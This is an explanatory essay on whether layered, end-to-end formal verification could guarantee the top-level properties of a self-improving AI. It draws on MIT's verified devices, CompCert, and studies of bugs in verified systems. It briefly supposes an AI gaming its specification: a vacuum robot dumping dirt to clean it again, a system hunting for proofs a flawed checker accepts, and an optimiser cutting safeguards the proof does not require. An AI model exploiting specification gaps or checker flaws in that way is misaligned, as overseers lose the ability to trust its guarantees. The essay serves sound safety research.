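# Can layered formal verification guarantee the top-level properties of a self-improving AI?

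## The proposal and what it would need to be true

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or computer chip meets a written description of how it should behave. Researchers have used it to build small complete systems in which one proof covers everything from the application down to the processor. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs or modifies its successors, which do the same in turn. AI systems already do parts of that work under human direction. In 2026 Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer science professor who builds verified compilers and hardware, suggested in the essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that a lesson from the small verified systems may carry over to self-improving AI. The lesson is that once a proof covers how the whole system must behave toward the outside world, nobody needs to trust the descriptions of the parts inside.

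### What a proof about a program covers

Take a routine that puts a list of numbers in increasing order. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to write down in logic what "correct" means. The result is a formal specification: a statement in logic of what a system must and must not do. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* has the usual one for sorting. A function *f* is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list *al*,

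$$\text{Permutation}(al,\ f(al)) \ \wedge\ \text{sorted}(f(al))$$

Under this specification, the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, in sorted order. Without the permutation clause, a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would count as a correct sorting routine, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The sorted clause is also needed, because a program that returned every list unchanged would satisfy the permutation clause.

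Insertion sort works roughly the way a card player arranges a hand. It sets one number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts that number where it belongs. The proof starts with a lemma that inserting a number into a sorted list this way gives a sorted list. An empty list is already sorted. If the routine correctly sorts every list of some length, it also sorts every list one item longer, because it sorts all but one of the items and, by the lemma, the list is still sorted after it inserts the remaining one. It therefore sorts lists of every length. This reasoning, which proves a starting case and then a step from each case to the next, is called mathematical induction. A similar argument establishes that no number goes missing.

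Testing can't check a program on every possible input. There are 2^320, or about 10^96, different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so even a billion tests would cover almost none of them. Usually this doesn't matter much, because most bugs show up on ordinary inputs, but sometimes it does. Tim Peters designed a sorting algorithm called TimSort for the programming language Python in 2002. It later became the default in Java and on Android phones, which put it on billions of devices by the estimate of Stijn de Gouw and Frank de Boer. When they tried to prove the Java version correct with a verification tool called KeY, they found that they couldn't because TimSort had a bug. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, the routine crashed on large inputs arranged in a specific way, and an earlier attempt to fix the error had been wrong.

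De Gouw then corrected the routine and proved the corrected version, which took more than two million inference steps. No human referee will carefully read two million steps, so a program has to check them. Researchers who verify whole systems mostly use proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL4 or Lean. A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes how a person checks the short, readable statement of the theorem, while Lean checks the long mechanical argument for it. AI has recently made the long part much easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a single project for which Anthropic's model Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, though he adds that systems people call formally verified can still have bugs.

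One reason is that "verified" always means "verified against some specification". *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2019) proves that the corrected TimSort always finishes and never throws an exception, the kind of error that crashed it before. That was the property in doubt, and it was worth proving, but a routine that always returns an empty list would also satisfy it. No proof assistant can check that a specification matches what people intended, because it has no access to their intentions. Students who work through the Princeton edition of *Insertion Sort* write two different definitions of "sorted" as a precaution. If the definitions agree, a mistake in either is less likely, but their agreement doesn't prove that either is the right one.

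### Layers, and which of them anyone has to trust

A proof about a sorting routine's source code is useful only if the computer executes that code correctly. Several layers lie between the source code and the electrical signals. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, a processor executes the machine code, and the processor is built from a design that engineers wrote in a specialised language. A bug in any of these layers can make the routine sort incorrectly, even if the proof about its source code is flawless.

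Each pair of neighbouring layers needs a contract. Chlipala lists four for an ordinary computer. The application specification is the contract between what users want and what the program does. The programming language's semantics, a formal account of what its programs mean, is the contract between the program and the compiler. The machine language's semantics is the contract between the compiler and the processor. The fourth is the semantics of the hardware-description language in which engineers wrote the processor.

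In this stack, the application specification is also the top-level specification, which states how the whole system must behave toward the outside world. The contracts between adjacent lower layers are intermediate specifications. The bottom-level specification is the assumed behaviour of whatever the system runs on, such as circuits or physics. Chlipala grants that a sceptic can keep asking what lies beneath each level, all the way down to quantum mechanics, so engineers have to pick a level and assume its behaviour.

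The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proved guarantee to hold in reality. In *AI Alignment at Which Abstraction Level*, a later essay, Chlipala says it usually includes the hardware (if the proof covers only software), the verification tool (if nobody has verified it), and the operating system the tool runs on. Intermediate specifications, such as the definition of a programming language, seem at first to be part of the trusted base too, and the worst part. The definition of a popular language can fill a book, while the specification of a small but important program may need only a page, so anyone who wanted to trust the page would apparently have to trust the book first.

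End-to-end verification removes the book from the trusted base by proving all the layers together, in one logic, as a single theorem that links the bottom-level specification to the top-level one. The intermediate specifications are used only within that proof, and a mistake in one of them either makes a neighbouring layer's proof fail or does not affect the final theorem. Chlipala writes that a sceptical auditor need not even read them. Only the top and bottom specifications and the software that checks the proof still need scrutiny.

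He states an important qualification in passing: the intermediate specifications are free of fatal flaws only in the respects that the top-level theorem covers. For example, the sorting specification above sets no time limit, so a routine that takes a century to sort five numbers satisfies it. Verifying the entire machine underneath it end to end would not reveal the problem.

### Why a test of one version says little about the next

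Suppose an AI system passes every test its makers can devise and then writes its successor, the version that results from one round of self-modification. The successor is a different program, so the old test results are only indirect evidence about it. They bear on it only insofar as they show that the old version tends to design good successors, which is much harder to test than whether it answers questions well. The makers can run the tests again, but they wrote them for the old version's abilities and likely failures, and the successor is meant to have new abilities. TimSort had a rare failure that nobody caught for years, and a rewritten TimSort could have had a different one.

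The number of rounds also matters. If each rewrite independently has a 99% chance of preserving some property, the chance that the property survives a hundred rewrites is about 37%, and for five hundred it falls below 1%. These figures only illustrate how quickly small chances of failure accumulate, since the true odds for any real system are unknown and successive rounds would hardly be independent. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala worries more specifically that a "small" misalignment between the early systems and their makers can grow as the systems gain power, perhaps too fast for people to notice and react.

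Proof is attractive here because induction works for successive versions of a system as well as it does for lists. If we can prove that the first version meets the specification, and that any version that meets it will produce only successors that also meet it, then every version meets it and nobody needs to examine each one. Chlipala gives essentially this argument for compilers that compile themselves.

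### What Chlipala proposes

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* begins with the old story of a genie who grants wishes literally. Chlipala sees the same hazard in writing specifications and in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. A self-improving superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be an especially dangerous genie because it could use all its ability to find loopholes.

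He argues that a larger proof can leave less to trust, meaning less that people have to get right by careful reading. He supposes that most people expect alignment to get harder as systems grow, because every added part is another thing to specify and another place to go wrong. But if a proof covers only the sorting routine, people have to trust the definition of the programming language. If it also covers the compiler, they no longer have to trust that definition. If it extends down through the processor, they no longer have to trust the definition of machine language either.

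He extends these lessons to AI in two sentences at the end, writing that they "may generalize" to recursively self-improving superintelligences. He says it will still be hard to get the top-level specification right, but people could stop worrying about "properly encapsulated internals". This is attractive for a system that redesigns itself because the internals would change most from version to version and would also be the hardest part for people to understand.

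Chlipala presents this only as a suggestion, with no theorem about self-improving AI and no design for such a system. Right after making it, he objects that people have verified computing stacks by assuming perfect knowledge of the level below, whereas AI agents will have to cope with uncertainty and even hostile platforms. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, he expects that superintelligent systems would get such wide latitude to make plans and transform the world "as to defy concise specification". In *AI Alignment at Which Abstraction Level*, he calls himself a newcomer to alignment and asks readers to poke holes. He is far less tentative about the risk of going without formal verification, writing in the same essay that, in his experience, any complex system that has not been rigorously formally verified is almost certainly incorrect.

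### Five conditions

The underlying question predates the essay by more than a decade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark drafted *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which includes among its long-term topics the verification of systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession". They also wrote down the general form of any theorem about a verified agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In Chlipala's setting φ is the bottom-level specification and ψ the top-level one. For a system that passes through versions V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, the guarantee people would want is

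$$\text{for every } n:\quad \varphi \ \Rightarrow\ V_n \text{ satisfies } \psi$$

For this to be provable, and for the proof to protect anyone, five things have to be true.

1. The layers' proofs compose. Somebody has to be able to join the separate proofs about separate parts into one theorem. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought this most promising for AI agents with a "componentized architecture", in which prediction, goals and learning sit in distinct modules and the guarantees about the modules add up to a guarantee about the agent. They also noted that the field lacked the formal "algebra" to define and compare such designs. Chlipala's phrase "properly encapsulated" belongs under this heading too. If a part can affect the outside world by a route that its specification leaves out, the joined proof does not cover what that part does.

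2. The guarantee survives each rewrite. A proof about V₁ alone is a proof about a system that will soon be obsolete. The inductive argument needs a step that applies at every round, including a round in which the system changes how it designs successors, and a single unproved successor breaks the chain for all the versions after it. What passes from one version to the next must therefore be more than good behaviour. It has to include the disposition, or the obligation, to hand the same guarantee on.

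3. The proof checker stays trustworthy. The checker remains in the trusted base however many layers the proof covers, and if a bug lets it accept one false proof, the guarantee is gone from that round on. With a sorting routine the danger is an honest mistake. A self-improving system might instead search very hard for anything the checker will accept, or might have reasons to replace the checker with a faster one. There is also an obstacle in logic itself, which the 2015 document mentions and which comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: a sufficiently powerful formal system can't, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of another system like itself.

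4. The bottom-level specification is true of the real world. The theorem is conditional, and where φ is false it guarantees nothing. For a sorting routine φ says something like "the memory returns what the program stored in it", which hardware makers can very nearly deliver. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark saw here perhaps the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI: ordinary software has a fixed and known machine underneath it, while an AI system, above all a robot, acts in surroundings that its designers know only in part. Such a system needs a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a programme for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, treats the world model as a component that people must build in its own right, alongside a safety specification and a verifier that checks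 the one relative to the other.

5. The top-level specification says what people want. The 2015 document borrows an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner whose makers ask it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, the best way to meet the request is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. The makers should have asked for a clean floor. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* has a name for this kind of failure, the "world-spec gap": the computer did what it should have done according to the specification, and the "should" was wrong. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark point out that nobody can verify a specification against "beneficial" or "desirable", because those words have no separate formal definition to prove anything about. Length adds to the trouble. Chlipala warns that when a specification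 contains *N* distinct concerns, the proof may have to deal with the interaction of every pair, on the order of *N*² cases, so that twenty concerns could mean some four hundred. Sorting needs two clauses, and one of them is easy to forget.

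## A lightbulb controller and a garage-door opener proved from software to hardware

Adam Chlipala's group at MIT has twice joined proofs about separate layers into a single theorem about a working device. The first device, from 2021, switches a lightbulb on and off on command from a network. The second, from 2024, opens and closes the door of a Lego garage only for its owner. Both are simple, but they handle real network traffic and use a standard instruction set, the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* that the few earlier attempts had made the task easier by restricting how the application could interact with its surroundings, inventing simplified instruction sets, or using unrealistic input and output.

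### The lightbulb controller

The application waits for packets from the network, checks whether each one is a valid command, and sets the switch. Below it, device drivers exchange data with an Ethernet card. The group wrote both in Bedrock2, a small language resembling C. A compiler translates Bedrock2 into machine code for RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial chips also use. This code runs on a RISC-V processor whose four-stage pipeline lets it work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. The group runs the processor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits, instead of having a custom chip made.

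All of this exists inside the proof assistant Rocq as one mathematical object, and the theorem is about that object. Load the compiled program into the processor's memory and start it. Whatever arrives from the network, and however long the controller runs, the record of everything the processor has exchanged with its devices is the beginning of a record that the specification allows:

$$\forall t.\ \ \text{the processor can produce } t \ \Rightarrow\ \exists t'.\ \ t \text{ is a prefix of } t' \,\wedge\, \text{Allowed}(t')$$

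An allowed record begins with the start-up of the Ethernet card, followed by any number of rounds. In each round, the controller either finds no packet, receives an invalid packet and ignores it, or receives a valid command and sets the switch accordingly. The definition of "allowed" contains nothing about Bedrock2, the compiler or RISC-V.

The theorem rules out wrong actions but not inaction, because it only requires the record to be a prefix of an allowed one. A processor that froze after start-up could still satisfy it, since the short record it left could be the beginning of an allowed one.

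The trusted base includes the definition of an allowed record, the meaning of the hardware-description language, and Rocq's proof checker with its standard axioms. The theorem covers "everything digital", according to MIT CSAIL's project page *High-Assurance Hardware*. It doesn't cover the tools that turn the processor's description into a configuration for the FPGA, the FPGA itself, the Ethernet card or the bulb, so it would still hold if the bulb burnt out.

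### The garage-door opener

The second project, the garage-door opener, leaves out the processor design but verifies harder software. Anyone on the Internet can send the opener a packet, but only the holder of a certain private key should be able to move the door. The opener uses public-key authentication, which lets it check that a sender has the private key without knowing the key. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) describes the opener as a server for flipping one bit of state, which here represents whether the door is open or closed.

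The proof covers all the software on the device, from the elliptic-curve mathematics on which authentication depends, through the routines that do the arithmetic and the code that handles packets, to the compilers that turn everything into RISC-V machine code. The team wrote some libraries as mathematical functions and reasoned about them with equations, much as in school algebra. They wrote others as C-like programs, or even machine code, and used separation logic, which tracks which part of memory each routine may touch. The project draws on Fiat Cryptography, a tool that generates elliptic-curve arithmetic code together with proofs that it is correct. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) reports that by 2018 Chrome was using code from that tool to establish most of its secure web connections.

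In the doctoral thesis *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen summarises the result as showing that the server's machine code will "always eventually satisfy a trace predicate". This means that from any point in its run, the server will reach a point at which its record of inputs and outputs meets the specification. The theorem is stronger than the lightbulb's in that it rules out an opener that freezes. It also guarantees that the server stays within a fixed amount of memory.

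Proving this was difficult because the formal semantics of Bedrock2 covers only programs that finish, as *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) explains, and a server should never finish. The group therefore treats the server as an endless loop around a program that does finish. If each pass through the loop ends and leaves the device in a state from which the next pass can safely start, then by induction every pass behaves correctly.

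The opener's trusted base includes no compiler, and Rocq's checker is the only verification tool in it. The base does include the definition of RISC-V machine language, because the theorem extends only as far as machine code. The specification describes which elliptic-curve calculation a message must pass. To conclude that only the owner can open the door, one must also assume that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Proofs of other cryptographic code need similar assumptions. Appel's *Modular Verification for Computer Security* describes a proof that a widely used message-authentication program is secure, provided that the core of a standard hash function behaves unpredictably, an assumption that nobody knew how to prove.

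These proofs took a lot of work for such simple devices. Erbsen calls the research a "several-year, several-person" exploration, although that includes building languages, compilers and proof methods that other projects can reuse. The garage-door team found that productivity varied widely with the combination of tool and task. Verifying a single part can be much faster. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a separate project in which researchers verified one Ethernet driver in about three person-months, after transcribing it by hand from C. They expected later drivers to take less time.

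### Why the intermediate specifications drop out

Let *B* be the bottom-level specification, the assumed behaviour of the circuits. Let *T* be the top-level specification, the list of allowed records. Between them is *S*, the definition of RISC-V machine language. The hardware proof shows that if the circuits behave as assumed, the processor executes machine language as *S* defines it. The software proof shows that on any machine that obeys *S*, the compiled program produces only allowed records. Together:

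$$(B \Rightarrow S)\ \wedge\ (S \Rightarrow T)\ \ \Longrightarrow\ \ (B \Rightarrow T)$$

An auditor can skip *S* because it is only a lemma and does not appear in the conclusion. More layers add more lemmas, but none of those appear in the conclusion either.

*S* can be too strong or too weak. If it specifies something that the processor doesn't do, the proof of *B* ⇒ *S* fails, which *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* calls failing "from below". If it omits something that the software needs, the proof of *S* ⇒ *T* fails, which the paper calls failing "from above".

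An error in *S* can survive both proofs. Suppose the group misread the RISC-V manual on some obscure instruction, and their processor makes the same mistake. Then *B* ⇒ *S* holds, because the processor does what *S* describes. If the lightbulb program also works under the mistaken definition, *T* follows too, even though the processor is not a proper RISC-V processor and might crash on somebody else's software.

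The garage-door opener has no such protection. Its theorem has the form *S* ⇒ *T*, and the opener runs on a microcontroller whose design the proof doesn't cover. If the definition of RISC-V is wrong about an instruction that the opener uses, the theorem doesn't describe the real microcontroller. The opener project therefore has to assume the same definition that the lightbulb project uses as a lemma.

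There is some evidence, short of proof, that the group got the definition of RISC-V right. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group first built the controller from conventional parts, with a commercial RISC-V chip and C code compiled by the standard compiler GCC. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately, and showed that each replacement worked with the conventional version of the other half. A serious misreading of RISC-V would probably have made one of these combinations fail.

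### Reading element 101 of 100

Undefined behaviour in programming languages makes disagreements between layers especially dangerous. For example, if a C program stores a sequence of 100 elements and then tries to read the 101st, the language places no requirement on what happens next. The reason is speed. Compilers rewrite programs to make them faster, and many rewrites are safe only if the program never does certain things. No compiler can always determine whether a program will do them, so the language makes the programmer responsible for avoiding them.

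Suppose one team verifies an application, another verifies the compiler, and nobody joins the proofs. In Chlipala's example, the application team assumes that reading the 101st element returns a safe default value, while the compiler team treats the read as undefined.

Each team's proof is correct by its own definition, but the combined program can still fail. Suppose the application reads element *i* and only then checks that *i* is at most 100, stopping if it isn't. Because the read would be undefined if *i* were above 100, the compiler may assume that *i* is in range and delete the check as redundant. The compiled program then keeps running when *i* is above 100, which the check was meant to prevent.

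A joint proof must use a single definition of the language. If the read returns a default value under that definition, the compiler's proof fails because the compiled code returns whatever is in the next memory location. If the definition leaves the read undefined, the application's proof fails because nothing can be proved about what the program does after the read. Someone then has to change either the compiler so that it handles the case or the application so that it checks *i* before reading.

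The MIT projects build this strictness into the semantics of the language, with a technique called omnisemantics. The basic statement is that a command *c*, started in state *s*, is certain to end in a state with property *Q*. Where the language leaves a value open, such as the initial contents of a newly allocated piece of memory, the rule demands a proof for every possible value *v*:

$$\big(\forall v.\ Q(s[x:=v])\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{"set } x \text{ to an unspecified value", started in } s, \text{ ends in } Q$$

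An undefined operation has no rule, so nobody can prove anything about a program that might perform one. According to Erbsen, this style greatly simplified the proofs about compilers.

### One logic, and only the properties in the theorem

The chain from *B* to *T* holds only if *S* means exactly the same thing in both proofs, which is hard to arrange when two teams use different proof assistants. Appel recounts how the seL4 team tried to connect its operating-system kernel, verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, to CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. The two logics were not directly compatible, and each project had its own formal reading of the C standard. The seL4 team could not rule out a mismatch between these readings, especially where an operating system deliberately breaks the standard's rules to control the hardware. The team gave up on the connection and instead compiled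 the kernel with GCC and checked the resulting machine code against the source.

Even in a single logic, an error in *S* is harmless only for the properties that *T* mentions. Running time is the best-known omission. Instruction sets traditionally describe what each instruction computes but not how long it takes, so that designers can make processors faster. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks disclosed in 2018, extract secrets by measuring how a processor's shortcuts affect timing. They can work even on a processor that satisfies an accurate specification of its results.

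A proof of correct results doesn't limit what can leak, as *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) explains. A specification may let the processor choose when to respond to an interrupt, a signal from an outside device. A processor that responds at once if a secret bit is 1, and waits if it is 0, makes a permitted choice each time but reveals the bit to anyone watching.

Their remedy is to put timing into the theorem. They extend the instruction-set specification with a list of events that may affect timing, such as the memory addresses that a program uses. In the simplest version, with no free choices left to the processor, the property is as follows. Let *O*<sub>ISA</sub> be the record of those events and *O*<sub>μ</sub> everything an observer could see of the circuit, clock cycle by clock cycle. Then for all public data *p*:

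$$\big(\forall k_1,k_2,n.\ O^n_{\text{ISA}}(p,k_1)=O^n_{\text{ISA}}(p,k_2)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(\forall k_1,k_2,m.\ O^m_{\mu}(p,k_1)=O^m_{\mu}(p,k_2)\big)$$

If the listed events don't depend on the secret *k*, then neither does anything observable at the circuit. The team proved a more general version for a pipelined processor and combined it with a check of an encryption program. The result is one Rocq theorem about timing, whose proof uses the extended instruction-set specification but whose statement doesn't mention it.

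This supports Chlipala's claim about intermediate specifications, but it also shows how much work an omission at the top can create. Once *T* had to cover timing, the old contract between hardware and software was no longer enough, and the team had to devise a new one along with new proof methods. The new theorem still does not cover leaks through power consumption or attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and the processor supports only a minimal set of instructions.

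### Does a correctness proof rule out code injection?

In a code-injection attack, an intruder sends input that makes a system run the intruder's own program. A common route is the buffer overflow, in which input runs past the end of the memory set aside for it and overwrites whatever comes next. There are many other routes, and people keep finding more. Chlipala argues that a functional-correctness proof blocks them all without anyone having to list them, and that proving nearly any theorem about a program's behaviour is enough.

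Suppose a team has proved that a system's behaviour lies within *T* for every possible input, and *T* doesn't permit everything the machine can do. Then no input can let an attacker run whatever program they choose. If one did, the attacker could pick a program whose behaviour lies outside *T*, which would contradict the proof.

Chlipala uses a program that finds the shortest route through a network to show how little *T* has to contain. One could prove that the program returns a shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that it returns a list of points in the network. A buffer overflow that let an attacker take over the program would falsify all three, so proving even the weakest rules it out. Likewise, the lightbulb specification describes only how the controller should handle packets, but no packet can recruit the controller into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that attack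 others, because the controller would have to send traffic that no allowed record contains.

I think the argument is sound as far as it goes, but it covers less than it might seem to.

The contradiction depends on the attacker's ability to run *any* program. A less powerful attacker may still be able to do damage that *T* allows. Appel's specification for a routine that finds the smallest number in a list requires only that the result be no greater than any number in the list. A routine that always returned the lowest number the computer can represent would satisfy it. A proof of this specification rules out a complete takeover, since an intruder in full control could return a number that is too large, but not a flaw that only lets an intruder lower the result.

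The proof also has to reach the level at which the attack happens. If it treats memory as an unlimited supply of separate lists, buffer overflows can't occur in the model, so the theorem doesn't protect against them in the real machine. Both MIT proofs extend at least to machine code, where program and data are bytes in the same memory. A specification that leaves out time doesn't rule out timing side channels, because an attacker can learn a secret from the timing of correct responses without making the system violate the specification.

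The argument also doesn't cover harm that the specification permits. A thief who steals the garage owner's private key can open the door without injecting anything, and the opener will have worked exactly as proved. An attacker can do more when the specification permits more, which matters for the superintelligent systems Chlipala has in mind because he expects them to have very wide latitude. A specification that let an agent send almost any message and run almost any program would still rule out some takeovers in principle, but it might already allow most of what an attacker wanted.

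### Replacing a proved part

Neither device modifies itself, but the proofs make both easier for people to modify. Erbsen and colleagues structured the lightbulb proof so that they could improve one component without revisiting the rest. An engineer who designs a faster processor has to prove *B* ⇒ *S* for the new design but can reuse the existing proof of *S* ⇒ *T*. Even *S* can change without changing *T*, as long as someone redoes the proofs on both sides of it.

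AI systems can now do some of this work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) tests this on a library for elliptic-curve cryptography. The researchers held fixed the code, the contracts that the library offers its users, and a trusted library of definitions. An AI system called CryptoProver had to write all the intermediate specifications and the proofs. For a function that encodes points on a curve, for example, it had to find and prove the statements that connect the arithmetic to the promised encoding. Nobody needs to trust the AI's choice of statements, because they are only lemmas used to prove the fixed contracts.

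In that experiment the code stayed the same and people set the task. In the MIT projects, too, people decided what to replace and when. The lightbulb and garage-door specifications cover packets, a switch and a door, but don't specify how a device should design its successor. *Granite* also assumes that its processor's instruction memory is read-only, so a program running on that processor can't rewrite itself. A verified compiler that compiles itself comes closer to self-improvement than either device.

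Engineers also designed every part of these devices for a purpose they could write down. A driver delivers packets, and a compiler preserves the meaning of a program, so engineers can specify what each part must guarantee to the parts around it. Neither device contains a component that learned its behaviour from data. Chlipala acknowledges that much current AI relies on such components for its main job, and that there is no way to prove in advance that they won't behave unexpectedly. Nobody yet knows what the intermediate specifications would be inside a large neural network.

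## Verified software that still had bugs

Several teams have looked for bugs in software that other people had proved correct. They usually found some in the specifications, the unproved code around the proved code, or the tools that checked the proofs, but almost never in the code that the proofs covered.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was almost certainly wrong. This works only if every program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith must avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and 52 kinds of behaviour that the standard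 leaves to each compiler.

The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including CompCert, the C compiler verified in Rocq. Six of CompCert's bugs silently produced wrong code. All six were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof didn't yet cover. In one short function, for example, CompCert mishandled a comparison between signed numbers and treated −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs were in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number that has only 16 bits in the real instruction. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the result, so these two bugs didn't silently produce wrong code. CompCert also crashed on a handful of programs.

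Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end, which rewrites programs to make them faster, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. About six CPU-years of testing failed to make CompCert's early 2011 development version mistranslate a program. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, which is the remedy Chlipala would recommend.

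### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, using a protocol to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and each prototype came with a machine-checked proof that its servers implement the protocol correctly. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a tool reordered and duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and made the operating system return errors.

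"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three formally verified systems. None were in the protocols, although the researchers looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months. They also sampled 555 known bugs from one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Twelve of those were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

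Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part of a server to the network and the disk. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. One bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside a value it asked the server to look up, because the server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but also accepted them inside a client's data. Chlipala's argument about code injection doesn't apply to this bug, because unproved code split the text into commands before the proved code received it.

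Another Verdi bug crashed a server in code that Rocq had generated from the proved program. If one server had been offline while the others handled more than 500,000 requests, the list of what it had missed was so long that the server compiling it ran out of stack memory. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover memory use. The garage-door opener's theorem does cover memory use, so its proof could not have been completed with a fault like this in the code.

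Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's developers used a program called NuBuild to run the verifier on each file. NuBuild stopped reading the verifier's output after the error count, so it missed the crash message that appeared later if the prover failed. A separate packaging mistake made the prover crash. Together, the two faults caused NuBuild to pass every program, including one that asserted something false. Both faults were outside the part of the verifier that checks proofs.

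The last two bugs were in specifications, and the more instructive one was in IronFleet's. If a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and the server has to recognise the repeat to avoid, for example, adding to a counter twice. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since their definition of consistency doesn't include handling each request exactly once. They added a code comment explaining this.

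A human engineer would have had little reason to delete the code that recognises repeated requests, but an automated optimiser might delete it. If the optimiser were told only to make the server faster and keep the proof passing, that code would be an obvious thing to cut, because the proof would still pass without it.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests specifications by breaking the implementation at random, for instance by removing a statement, and then running the verifier. If the broken version passes, the specification probably has a gap. On three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement. But it can only find requirements that the existing code happens to meet, because it can't remove a safeguard that nobody wrote.

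### What CompCert's users still trust

A decade after the Csmith tests, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code. Its users have to trust:

- CompCert's formal definition of C, which has to match what the standard and ordinary programmers mean by C;
- the unproved steps that prepare the source code, including preprocessing and part of the parsing;
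- Rocq's proof checker, in which people have found about one critical bug a year;
- the tool that translates CompCert from Rocq into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler;
- the formal description of each processor's assembly language;
- the unproved code that expands and prints the final assembly instructions;
- the assembler and linker, which come from other compilers;
- the conventions for exchanging data with code from other compilers, and the C library's memory allocator, which the proof assumes never runs out.

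None of the bugs Monniaux and Boulmé found was in the proved parts. Most were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions. One version of CompCert, for example, printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. The bug survived because few programs use the instruction. The translation into OCaml gets much more attention from academics, but it had caused no known cases of wrong code. They suggest that systematic testing of the printing code would do more good than further work on the logic.

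Their most worrying example for self-modification is a set of errors that apparently did no harm. Some of CompCert's instructions stand for short sequences of processor instructions. Unproved code writes out each sequence, and the proof relies on a separate file that lists the registers (the processor's small internal storage slots) the sequence overwrites. For several processors, the list was incomplete. This apparently never produced wrong code, because CompCert happened to keep nothing it needed in the unlisted registers.

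One of the missing registers holds the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when a function ends. Many compilers save time by not backing up that address in functions that call no other functions. CompCert did this only partially, and only on PowerPC. If someone had added the same optimisation for two other kinds of processor, every proof would still have gone through, but some compiled programs would have been wrong.

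An error in an intermediate specification doesn't affect what an end-to-end theorem guarantees, but this error was in the description of the underlying machine, which the theorem still depends on. A finished program can run for years without trouble if it never relies on the false part of that description. A program that keeps rewriting itself for speed is more likely to rely on it eventually, because if the description wrongly lists something as safe to overwrite or skip, doing so looks like a way to save time.

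### Checking a specification against a quadrillion requests

Amazon's cloud service has an engine that decides whether to allow each request, about a billion times a second. It applies rules that customers write, and an error could expose their data or lock them out. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the engine with a verified one. The old engine had no formal specification, so the team had to work one out from its code and documentation, and had no way to prove that it was correct.

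The team checked the specification in three ways. First, they made it executable so they could run it beside the old engine on the same inputs. Purely random inputs were nearly useless because a random request almost never matches a random rule, so both engines refuse it. The team therefore wrote generators that produced matching pairs of rules and requests, which uncovered 13 differences. Second, they proved 52 statements that ought to follow from the specification, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one allowing it.

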